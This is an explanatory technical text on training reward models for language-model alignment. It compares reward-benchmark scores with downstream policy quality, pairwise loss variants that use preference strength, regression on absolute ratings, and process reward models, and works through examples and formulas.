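Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found weak or even inverse correlations between a reward model's RewardBench score and the results of using it. They compared 31 open reward models on seven newer tests, but did not compare the policies (language models trained against a reward model) that these would produce. Models scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably average higher on the newer tests than models scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had begun to tune their models to the first version of RewardBench, because scores on the two versions agree less well for outside models than for models the team trained itself.

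How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its practical value depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven benchmarks of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. They then took the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average quality of these answers correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since choosing the best of 16 answers is much the same task as choosing the best of four, as RewardBench 2 requires.

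Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) to train the same language model against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, a range of nearly 19 points in ranking accuracy, all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a model trained directly on the preferences. The study used one small policy and took the best checkpoint of each run, so larger models or harder tasks might show more of a difference.

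The reward model's origin did matter. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different instruction-tuned models, even though both were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some top scorers on the benchmark hardly helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the finished model. In a comparison of training stages, switching to a base model with a higher test score can therefore make the final policy worse.

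Large gaps in accuracy can still affect how well the trained policy performs. Wang and colleagues ran PPO on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two reward models, their best one (94.1 on RewardBench) and an older one (88.8). They measured the policies on Arena Hard, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers to 500 difficult prompts with a reference model's answers. The starting policy scored 55.7. Training raised the score to 58.6 with the better reward model and lowered it to 49.3 with the older one. Replacing PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, while keeping the better reward model gave a score of 85.0, so the choice of algorithm affected the result far more than the five-point difference in ranking accuracy did.

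*Nemotron-Cascade* also found RewardBench useful as a rough guide, although higher scores didn't always mean better results on Arena Hard. Susceptibility to reward hacking, where a policy finds answers that score well without being good, mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy toward longer answers, whereas length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A fixed set of answers can't reveal this, because the policy later writes answers unlike any in the set. Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the spread of a reward model's scores across the policy's own answers, which Razin and colleagues (2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, found affects training.

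*R-Align* (2026) reports that, for judges that write out their reasoning, accuracy on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policies. All the judges scored between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. A stricter measure that also checks the judge's reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

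*CE-RM* attributes part of the gap to pairwise judges, which suit tests made of pairs but are awkward in reinforcement learning, where every answer needs its own score. Its 4-billion-parameter model scores answers one at a time and gets 89.0 on RewardBench, below the 93.3 of the best pairwise judge in its comparison. The paper nevertheless reports that the model improved policies more consistently than existing alternatives. The way the model generates its criteria was also changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from scoring answers one at a time.

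## Variants of the pairwise loss that use preference strength

The plain pairwise loss treats slight and overwhelming preferences the same, although labelers can often tell them apart. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked labelers how much better the preferred answer was, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Labelers were told to give a 3 if, for example, one answer was correct and the other wrong, and a 1 if the difference was minor or a matter of taste. If two answers seemed otherwise tied, they were to prefer the shorter. About 43% of the pairs with a winner had a strength of 1.

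The plain loss ignores these numbers, just as it ignores ties. It also treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous choice once a developer has reduced the votes to a majority label. Several variants restore some of this information, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that none has become standard.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Let *g* be the score gap and *m* the strength of the preference. The plain loss is −log σ(*g*), and its gradient with respect to *g* has size 1 − σ(*g*).

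*Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of language models from Meta, puts the strength inside the sigmoid as a margin:

loss = −log σ(*g* − *m*)

The gradient now has size 1 − σ(*g* − *m*), so a pair with a gap of *m* gets the same size of gradient as a tied pair under the plain loss. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four grades of preference, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Margins can also come from ratings, so the egg answers rated 5 and 2 would have a margin of 3. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) multiplies the margin by a coefficient that developers can tune.

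Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss, which puts the strength outside:

loss = −*m* log σ(*g*)

This multiplies the gradient by *m*, as if a pair with strength 3 appeared three times in the data. With either formula, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so strength changes the size of a pair's gradient but doesn't set a target for the gap.

Soft labels do. If *q* is the probability that the preferred answer really is better, then

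loss = −*q* log σ(*g*) − (1 − *q*) log σ(−*g*)

The gradient with respect to the gap is σ(*g*) − *q*, which is zero at *g* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). If a developer sets *q* to 0.6 for slight preferences and 0.95 for strong ones, the target gaps are 0.41 and 2.94. Training on a slight preference that already has a gap of 1 then reduces the gap toward 0.41, which never happens with a margin or a weight.

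Such probabilities can come from split votes. *Command A* derives some of its labels from the strength of human preferences and others from an ensemble of reward models. If the ensemble contradicts the human label, the pair moves to a lower-quality dataset.

### The losses on the same pairs

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on eight hypothetical pairs. The table shows the four pairs whose preference strength is 3, with the size of the gradient added in brackets.

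| Score gap | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

Suppose a pair has a preference strength of 3, and the model correctly scores the preferred response higher, by a gap of 1. The margin formula subtracts 3 from the gap to get −2, so the loss is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13, the same as for a pair that is wrong by 2 without a margin. A pair with a strength of 1 that the model ranks in the wrong order, with a gap of −1, also has this loss.

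Wang and colleagues suggest that a loss this high could push the model away from predictions it already gets right. The pair itself can't cause this, because its gradient still widens the gap. At a gap of 1, the scaled loss also has almost as large a gradient as the margin loss (0.81 against 0.88). The two losses differ more at the ends of the table. At a gap of 3, the margin loss still has a gradient of 0.50, against 0.14 for the scaled loss. On the badly misranked pair, the margin gradient can't exceed 1, while the scaled gradient reaches 2.86.

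All pairs train the same network, so each pair's influence depends on its share of the total gradient. Over the eight hypothetical pairs, 34% of the margin loss's gradient comes from pairs already in the right order, compared with 16% for the plain and scaled losses.

The margin loss also depends only weakly on preference strength early in training. When all gaps are near zero, a pair with a strength of 3 gets only 1.3 times the gradient of a pair with a strength of 1, whereas the scaled loss gives it three times as much. Wang and colleagues' training run was short, so this may be part of why the margin didn't improve their results.

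### Ratings as probabilities, and several answers at once

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It needs no score head. After reading the prompt and an answer, a language model already assigns a probability to each digit as the next token, and the method rescales those nine probabilities to add up to 1. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

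P(A beats B) = Σₛ *p*(A rated *s*) × *p*(B rated below *s*)

If A is equally likely to be rated 6 or 8, and B 5 or 7, A wins in three of the four combinations, so the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29. Training moves A's probability toward 9 and B's toward 1. Equal ratings don't count as wins for A, so even a slight preference pushes the two distributions apart. When the model is used, an answer's score is its average rating. The plain loss is a special case in which each answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve) of fixed width.

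A distribution can have two peaks, which the paper presents as a way to represent annotators who disagree. However, single votes from a divided group look the same as random choices from an indifferent one, so two peaks are not good evidence of a real split.

Replacing the ordinal loss with the plain loss on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1% across four benchmarks. If the plain-loss model had a newly added score head, the head may have caused some of that drop.

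The basic ordinal loss doesn't use preference strength. An optional extension has annotators mark each answer as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put its probability on scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. With the 32-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 66.1 to 67.3 on a benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness, but lowered it from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the quality marks for general data, which came from an AI model with light manual correction.

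A labeler who ranks several answers also gives more information than one pair can hold. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, train a reward model for questions about images and video with a cross-entropy loss over all the answers to a prompt:

loss = −log (exp(*r*(best)) / Σᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ))

With two answers, this cross-entropy loss is the same as the plain pairwise loss. With four answers scored 1.2, 0.4, −0.5 and −2, where the first is the best, the loss is 0.51. The gradient is −0.40 for the best answer and +0.27, +0.11 and +0.02 for the others, so among those three, training lowers the highest score the most. The loss doesn't use the order of the three losing answers. The Plackett-Luce ranking loss does, and it averaged 63.8 over six benchmarks, against 64.8 for cross-entropy.

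A conventional reward model with the plain loss averaged only 54.0 on the same base model, but the loss is probably not the main reason. The two losses differ only for prompts with more than two answers, which make up 35% of the full training set. The new model also processes all the answers in one input, so it can compare each answer with those before it. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the base model, the new model's lead shrank to 2.1 points (65.1 against 63.0), and the conventional model was ahead on three of the four image benchmarks.

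### Results with strength labels

Wang and colleagues' reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench when trained with the scaled loss, and 91.5 when trained with either the plain or the margin loss. The 1.2-point gap may be sampling error. Wang and colleagues also turned the three losses into versions of Direct Preference Optimization. The resulting language models scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled) on Arena Hard, with 95% intervals of nearly three points either way, so the differences are too small to show which loss is better.

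*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* offers some independent support. It used 31,000 role-play pairs with quality marks and weighted each pair by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two marks were. The weighting raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 63.5 to 64.2, and from 66.3 to 67.9 when the training data also included an equal amount of general data. The paper calls the weight a margin, but its formula puts the weight outside the sigmoid, so the experiment tests the scaled form. The test set has only 500 questions, so the smaller gain is weak evidence.

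*Llama 2* reports that adding a margin inside the sigmoid improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, and that larger margins helped more. The margins also shifted the distribution of scores, which the report warns can affect reinforcement learning. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvement had diminished as the amount of data grew.

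Other researchers have tried to work without human labels of preference strength. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates strength for existing preference data. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, training loss fell unusually fast while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. For these pairs, adding a margin alone helped little, soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and combining the two worked best. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence and reports better accuracy. The model's confidence adds no new information about what people prefer, so any such gain comes from a change in how training proceeds.

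### Skywork-Reward's comparison of losses

The best-known evidence for the plain loss comes from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the team behind Skywork-Reward-V2. The team trained Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B on about 82,000 pairs with the plain loss and seven alternatives. In the table, *m*, *T*, *t* and γ are fixed settings.

| Loss | Formula | Effect | RewardBench |
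|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(*g*) | | 93.8 |
| Temperature | −log σ(*g*/*T*) | Rescales the gap | 93.7 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(*g*))^γ log σ(*g*) | Puts less weight on easy pairs | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(σ(*g*) − 0.5, 0))^γ log σ(*g*) | Puts less weight on correctly ordered pairs only | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, *m* − *g*) | Pushes steadily until the gap reaches *m*, then stops | 93.3 |
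| Tempered log | (1 − σ(*g*)^(1−*t*)) / (1 − *t*), *t* < 0 | Nearly ignores pairs that are badly wrong | 92.9 |
| Margin MSE | (*g* − *m*)² | Pulls every gap toward *m* | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(*r*(A)) − log(1 − σ(*r*(B))) | Classifies each answer separately | 87.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain loss consistently outperforms the others, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Four of the seven alternatives score within half a point of it, well inside sampling error. The temperature version could hardly have scored much differently, because multiplying every score by *T* turns it back into the plain loss. When the team later removed thousands of training pairs whose prompts might have overlapped with RewardBench, the plain-loss model's score rose by 0.5, as much as the spread among the top five losses.

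The cross-entropy result is the clearest, and it contradicts an earlier one. Sun and colleagues trained small models on frozen embeddings and found that essentially the same classifier beat the pairwise loss. Here the whole 27-billion-parameter network was trained, and the classifier scored 6.2 points lower than the pairwise loss. Most of the gap came from the Chat category, where the classifier scored 74.9 against 95.8.

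### Why the findings differ

The simplest explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Skywork-Reward's margins are the same for every pair, so its alternative losses used no more information about preferences than the plain loss did. Wang and colleagues gave their scaled loss a human judgment of preference strength for each pair. Strength labels may well help even if reshaping the loss without them does not.

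Strength labels would also have helped less with the Skywork data. About 73% of its pairs come from synthetic datasets in which another reward model scored five answers and only the best and worst were kept. This removes many of the pairs with answers of similar quality, which a weighted loss would give less weight.

Data size is a less convincing explanation. If preference strength were useful only because data was scarce, the margin should have helped more with the smaller dataset. But it had no overall benefit with the 6,766 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, while it helped on clear pairs for Llama 2, whose reward models could draw on about 2.9 million comparisons. The explanation does fit Meta's experience with Llama 3, and a model that sees enough pairs could learn from inconsistent labels which differences are small.

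The base models also differed, and Yang and colleagues' results show that changing the base model can shrink a gap from eleven points to two. But weighting by preference strength has given higher scores on both a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so the effect doesn't seem limited to one model.

If the scaled loss does help, it may be because it puts less weight on noisy labels. Wang and colleagues note that labelers make more mistakes on slight preferences, and some of those labels may reflect only which answer was shorter. Weighting by strength cuts slight preferences' share of the total weight from 43% to between 20% and 27%. A developer could check whether the individual strengths matter by shuffling them among the pairs and training again. Any gain that remained would have to come from something other than the labelers' judgments of strength.

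In comparisons between training pipelines, the baseline should use the same loss as the longer pipeline. Otherwise, a point or so of the gain credited to an extra stage could come from the switch from the plain to the scaled loss.

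## Regression on absolute ratings and how it compares in experiments

Rating regression does without comparisons. The reward model reads one answer and predicts the rating that people gave it, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (*r* − *y*)²

where *y* is the rating. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, ratings run from 0 (not helpful) through 3 (mostly helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). On that scale, the egg answers that earned 5 and 2 out of 5 would have a 4 and a 1.

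Suppose answer A is rated 4 and answer B is rated 1, and a half-trained model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The squared errors are 7.84 and 0.36. The gradient is 2(*r* − *y*), which is −5.6 for A and −1.2 for B, so training raises both scores. With a step size of 0.1, they would become 1.76 and 0.52. The pairwise loss would have lowered B's score because B lost the comparison, but regression raises it because it is below B's rating. Regression also trains the score head's constant *b*, which gives the scores a zero point, because the two gradients add up instead of cancelling as they do in the pairwise loss.

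The score head can have several outputs. HelpSteer2, the set of ratings that HelpSteer2-Preference extends, has five ratings for every answer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict all five, but a developer who wants to rank answers then has to combine the predictions into one score, usually with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × helpfulness + *w*₂ × correctness + … + *w*₅ × verbosity

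A negative weight on verbosity, for example, lowers the scores of wordy answers. The ratings don't show how much each attribute should count, so developers tend to fit the weights to preference pairs, which means a regression model with five outputs still needs some comparisons.

### What a fixed scale gives and what it costs

A regression model's scores usually stay within the range of its training ratings, and a 3 is supposed to mean the same thing whatever the question. A developer can therefore keep only the answers that score above 3. Wang and colleagues consider regression models the best choice for filtering instruction-tuning data for this reason. If the model scores each attribute separately, the scores also give a rough indication of what is wrong with an answer, such as high verbosity or low correctness.

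The scale is reliable only for answers like those that people rated. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) tested several metrics, models that score machine translations, on deliberately broken input. COMET-22, which learned by regression on human ratings, gave empty translations an average score of 57% and untranslated copies of the source text 70%. A cut-off at 50% would accept many empty translations.

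Raters also use the same scale differently. Suppose a strict rater would give egg answers A and B a 3 and a 1, and a lenient one would give them a 4 and a 3. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, both answers get a 3. Having the same person rate both answers preserves the order, though the absolute scores still depend on who did the rating. HelpSteer2 reduces the problem by averaging several people's ratings of each answer, but each label then costs several times as much.

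A five-point scale is also coarse. In HelpSteer2, both answers had the same helpfulness rating for about 27% of prompts, but annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of those pairs, or roughly 12% of all pairs. Conversely, 7.4% of pairs had different ratings but no overall preference, probably because annotators disagreed and their preferences averaged out to zero. Wang and colleagues cite survey research from 1985 that similarly found that rankings and ratings gave much the same overall picture but captured different aspects of what people preferred.

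A model that ranks answers wrongly can even have a lower squared error than one that ranks them correctly. If two answers have ratings of 3 and 2, a model that scores them 2.4 and 2.6 gets the order wrong with a total squared error of 0.72, while a model that scores them 4.5 and 1.0 gets the order right with an error of 3.25. Only experiments can show whether this happens often enough to matter in practice.

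### The same answers with both kinds of label

Few experiments can settle whether regression or pairwise ranking works better, because most datasets contain only ratings or only preferences. Ratings can be converted into preference pairs, but Wang and colleagues found that training on such pairs gave lacklustre results. They wanted ratings collected for regression and preferences collected for ranking, on the same prompts and answers. HelpSteer2-Preference was the first public dataset to provide both.

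HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Annotators rated each answer and then, in the same task, stated their preference or declared both answers invalid. The preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. People who have just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 are unlikely to prefer the lower-rated one, so the two kinds of label are probably more alike than if different people had supplied them. The dataset is therefore a conservative test of whether the label format matters.

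Starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward models that learned from one kind of label alone scored as follows on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Pairwise, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
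| Pairwise, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Pairwise, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The best regression model scores 0.3 points higher than the one trained with the scaled loss, well within sampling error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded, including how strong each preference was.

Regression leads the plain loss by 1.5 points, and a lead of 1.4 would already be hard to attribute to sampling error. But the lead doesn't seem to reflect a general weakness of comparisons. Safety alone contributes about a full point of it, and HelpSteer2's prompts and answers contain no unsafe content. The models must have got most of their ability to judge refusals from the base model, and the plain loss may have preserved less of it in this run. The margin loss has the same overall score as the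 plain loss but matches regression on Safety. The plain loss also has the best Reasoning score of the five.

The regression models had more training. They learned from about 20,000 answers for two epochs, while the pairwise models saw only the 13,532 answers in the 6,766 filtered pairs, and saw them once. The compute differed by the same factor of three, with 24 hours for regression and 8 for the pairwise loss on a machine with eight H100 chips. This isn't obviously unfair, since a second epoch made the pairwise models worse and a tie is useful to regression but useless to the plain loss. It does mean that the experiment compares two complete recipes, each near its best settings, and not two losses on identical data. (The helpfulness-only model has no attribute weights, so the search for weights on RewardBench can't have raised its score.)

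Wang and colleagues also trained pairwise judges on the same data, and these did worse than any of the reward models. A judge that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0. One that first wrote an explanation, modelled on the annotators' own, scored 88.1, although it had up to three explanations per pair to learn from. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0 as a judge with no extra training. They suspect that judging two answers together is harder because the model has to assess both before it can compare them.

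### Forty smaller base models

A much larger experiment on the same data seems to show that regression is far better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each one with the plain pairwise loss on HelpSteer2-Preference and, separately, with regression on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models. Its average score was 75.6, compared with 62.6 for the pairwise loss and 50 for guessing.

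The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but the results look odd when the models are grouped by size.

| Size of base model | Number of models | Regression, average | Pairwise, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion | 9 | 65.1 | 59.9 |
| 2.5 to 6.1 billion | 12 | 75.1 | 62.6 |
| Over 7 billion | 19 | 80.9 | 63.8 |

From the smallest group to the largest, the score rises by 16 points with regression but by only 4 with the pairwise loss. A training method that works should gain more than 4 points from a better base model. The pairwise loss can evidently gain more, since the 8-billion-parameter reward model by Liu and colleagues scores above 95 after training on far more pairs.

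Some of the pairwise runs appear to have failed. On Chat, the easiest category, Falcon3-7B-Instruct scored 50.6 and Falcon3-10B-Instruct 53.1 with the pairwise loss, so they had learned almost nothing about telling a strong model's answer from a weak one's. With regression, the same base models scored 96.6 and 95.5, and every regression model scored at least 84.6. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the pairwise loss, which fits these results.

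They also suggest that the gap narrows for stronger base models, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found hardly any difference at 70 billion parameters. But they report an average gap that grows from about 5 points in the smallest group to 17 in the largest, so the near-tie at 70 billion must have another explanation. One of their two examples, gemma-2-9b-it, scored 88.1 with regression and 72.3 with the pairwise loss, an above-average gap of 15.8 points. The other, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has a gap of 10.4.

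The comparison was also less even than it looks. Both methods got ten learning rates per model, but the regression models had several other advantages:

- Five ratings for each of about 20,000 answers make some 100,000 numbers to learn from. The pairwise runs had 6,766 labels of one bit each.
- Two epochs of regression come to roughly 600 updates if each answer counts as one example in a batch of 64. The pairwise runs had one epoch of about 106 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20.
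- Ahrabian and colleagues fitted the attribute weights on the validation pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference, trying values in steps of 0.05. The regression models therefore used some preference labels too, though the pairwise runs used the same validation pairs to pick a checkpoint.

The attribute weights are the least likely of these to matter much. Each model has only five, and in Wang and colleagues' study the five-attribute model scored slightly below the one that used helpfulness alone. The amount of label information is a more likely explanation, since 100,000 ratings are much harder to memorise than 6,766 preferences. The short schedule could also have hurt performance, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter models performed adequately with about 53 updates.

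Ahrabian and colleagues didn't try the scaled loss or a longer schedule, so it isn't clear how much of the 13-point gap better settings would close. Their results show that, for models of this size, a single pairwise run on a few thousand pairs is fragile and regression on the same answers is much less fragile. This is useful to a developer with a small budget, but it is little evidence of which loss is better when training succeeds.

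### Results that favour comparisons

In machine translation, the results go the other way. *Remedy* (2025) compares its own metric, ReMedy, which is trained with the pairwise loss, with COMET-22-DA, a regression metric built on the same base model, XLM-R-Large (0.5 billion parameters). ReMedy was 2.6 points more accurate at telling which of two translation systems is better and 0.9 points more accurate on individual translations, and both gains were statistically significant. *Remedy* attributes the difference to noise in the absolute ratings. The figure for individual translations is more relevant here, because ranking two translations of one sentence is much like ranking two answers to one prompt. However, COMET-22-DA is another group's finished model, so the training data and tuning may also have differed.

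Comparisons of larger metrics are also inconclusive. Tan and colleagues compare a 9-billion-parameter ReMedy with MetricX-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter regression metric. ReMedy scores much higher on whole systems (91.2 against 85.0), but the two are almost tied on individual translations, with averages of 58.9 and 58.8, though ReMedy leads by 5.8 points from English to Russian and trails by 5.2 from Chinese to English. The base models also differ, so the loss may explain little of either gap.

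Remedy-R, the newer metric by Tan and colleagues, uses both comparisons and absolute ratings. It analyzes two translations in writing, then scores each from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning rewards it only if its scores put the translations in the same order as the human scores, and the reward is larger when its scores are close to the human ones. Without that second term, scores of 100 and 99 would earn full reward for translations that people had scored 100 and 0. The 32-billion-parameter version matches ReMedy on whole systems (91.6) but is behind it on individual translations (55.2). It correctly gives empty translations a score of zero, but we can't attribute this to the comparisons, because Remedy-R also differs from the older metrics in its base model and in reasoning before it scores.

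The cleanest experiment in favour of comparisons concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because of their training data. In PRM800K, a standard dataset of maths solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct, so a model that calls nearly every step correct will look accurate. Only 14.2% of whole solutions are correct, because one wrong step spoils a solution that may contain a dozen good ones.

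False positives, meaning wrong steps that the model accepts, do particular harm when the scores choose among many solutions. Suppose a checker accepts every right solution and a share α of wrong ones, and the user picks at random among those it accepts. If a share *p* of all solutions is right, then with enough samples the chance of picking a right one approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α)

When *p* is 0.3, the ceiling is 38% for an α of 0.69 and 48% for an α of 0.47. Drawing more samples doesn't raise the ceiling. A checker that rejects some correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones has no such ceiling, although the user needs more samples to find a solution that passes.

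PRISM, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, applies the pairwise loss to a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. They took about 26,000 such pairs from PRM800K and made more by using a later step of a solution as the wrong choice at an earlier point. Such a step may be correct but come too soon, as when a solution gives the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying it. PRISM trains on easy pairs before hard ones and drops pairs that the model initially ranks in the wrong order.

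All versions in the comparison build on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model. The overall score comes from PRMBench, which tests whether such models find faulty steps.

| Training added to the existing model | False positives | False negatives | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Single-step labels, with the extra data | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
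| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The second row is close to a matched-data control, and it shows that the extra data did little without comparisons. The easy-to-hard ordering isn't the main cause either, since adding it to the 12,000-example version lowered false positives by only half a point. Part of the fall from 67.0% to 47.1% could come from a stricter cut-off, which accepts fewer wrong steps but also rejects more right ones. Agrawal and colleagues varied the cut-off to check this, and PRISM still had the better trade-off between the two kinds of error.

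However, the baseline uses cross-entropy to classify each step as right or wrong, rather than regression on ratings. The result is therefore closer to Liu and colleagues' test, in which a classifier scored 6.2 points below the pairwise loss. Some process reward models learn by squared error against values estimated by searching through possible solutions, but this experiment didn't include one. The pairwise loss also wasn't solely responsible for the result, because the base model had already learned to score steps from ordinary labels.

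### What separates the two groups of results

The experiments differ most clearly in the quality of their absolute labels. HelpSteer2 averages ratings from several people, and their agreement on helpfulness was 0.791, where 1 is perfect agreement, not far below the 0.878 for the filtered preferences. Ratings this consistent are good targets for regression. Translation ratings are noisier, and the step labels in PRM800K are heavily skewed toward "correct". Comparing two steps that follow the same partial solution removes this imbalance, because each pair always contains one correct step and one incorrect step.

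The number of pairs probably matters too. Regression's large wins came with 6,766 pairs, few enough that a model can easily memorise them and one unlucky run can produce a bad model. Tan and colleagues had about 60,000 pairs for Remedy-R, and adding extra wrong steps brought PRISM's pool to roughly 220,000 before filtering. But the pairwise loss lowered the process reward model's false positives by eight points with only 12,000 examples, so it can still help when the dataset is small.

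That model could already score steps before it saw any comparisons, whereas the 40 chat models began with a random score head and had to learn to score from the pairs alone. Wang and colleagues also got a better result, 93.7, when they started the scaled pairwise loss from their regression model. A few thousand comparisons may be enough to correct a reward model that already works, even if they are too few to train one reliably from scratch.

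## Why comparing answers within a prompt can help or hurt

Ratings often depend partly on the prompt, whatever the answer. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes that part, but it can also remove information about which answers are good. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off to explain why neither regression nor comparison is consistently better. The analysis gives both methods the same numerical ratings, so only the loss differs.

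One method is ordinary rating regression. The other, which we can call difference regression, fits the gap between the ratings of two answers to one prompt:

loss = ((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) − (*y*(A) − *y*(B)))²

If the egg answers have ratings of 4 and 1, the target gap is 3. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 have a gap of 0.8, so the loss is 4.84. Unlike the pairwise loss, this loss uses the size of the preference and stops changing the gap once it matches the target. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves either loss unchanged.

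The analysis rests on one assumption about the true reward:

reward = *f*(prompt, answer) + *b*(prompt)

The model can learn *f*, while the offset *b* can take any value that is the same for every answer to a prompt. For example, all the answers might get low ratings because the prompt is hard or because one strict rater scored them all. The offset doesn't affect which answer is best. The pairwise loss leaves such an offset free in the model's scores, but here the offset is in the labels, so rating regression trains the model to fit it.

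### How an offset can reverse a ranking

Suppose labelers score answers on a ten-point scale. On an easy prompt they give good answers an 8 and bad ones a 7, and on a hard prompt they give good answers a 3 and bad ones a 2, so a good answer always scores one point higher within each prompt. The data contain one good and three bad answers to the easy prompt, and three good and one bad to the hard prompt. A developer could end up with a mix like this by sending hard prompts to a stronger language model.

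Suppose a simple model's only input is whether an answer is good or bad. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average rating of each kind, which is (8 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.25 for good answers and (7 + 7 + 7 + 2)/4 = 5.75 for bad ones. The model therefore scores bad answers higher. Within each prompt, though, every good answer is rated exactly one point higher than every bad one, so difference regression learns the right gap.

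More data with the same mix would only make regression more likely to learn the wrong order. Lee and colleagues prove this for a nearly identical case with two candidate scoring functions, one of which ranks answers in the wrong order. With 100 sampled prompts, regression picks the wrong function with a probability of at least 99.98%. Difference regression needs only one prompt whose sampled answers include both kinds to pick the right function. With two answers per prompt, it fails less than 1% of the time after ten prompts.

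The reversal occurs only if the offset varies between prompts, the kind of answer in the data is correlated with the prompt, and the model can't represent the offset. With equal numbers of good and bad answers to each prompt, good answers would average 5.5 and bad ones 4.5, which is the right order. A model that could distinguish easy prompts from hard ones would fit all four ratings exactly. A real reward model takes the prompt as input, so it may seldom miss the offset as completely as this one does.

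### When differences carry too little signal

The opposite problem arises when answers to the same prompt rarely differ in quality. Suppose there is no offset, good answers average 8 and bad ones 7 on every prompt, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. A developer has 100 prompts with two answers each. The language model that wrote them is consistent, so 49 prompts have two good answers, 49 have two bad ones and only 2 have one of each.

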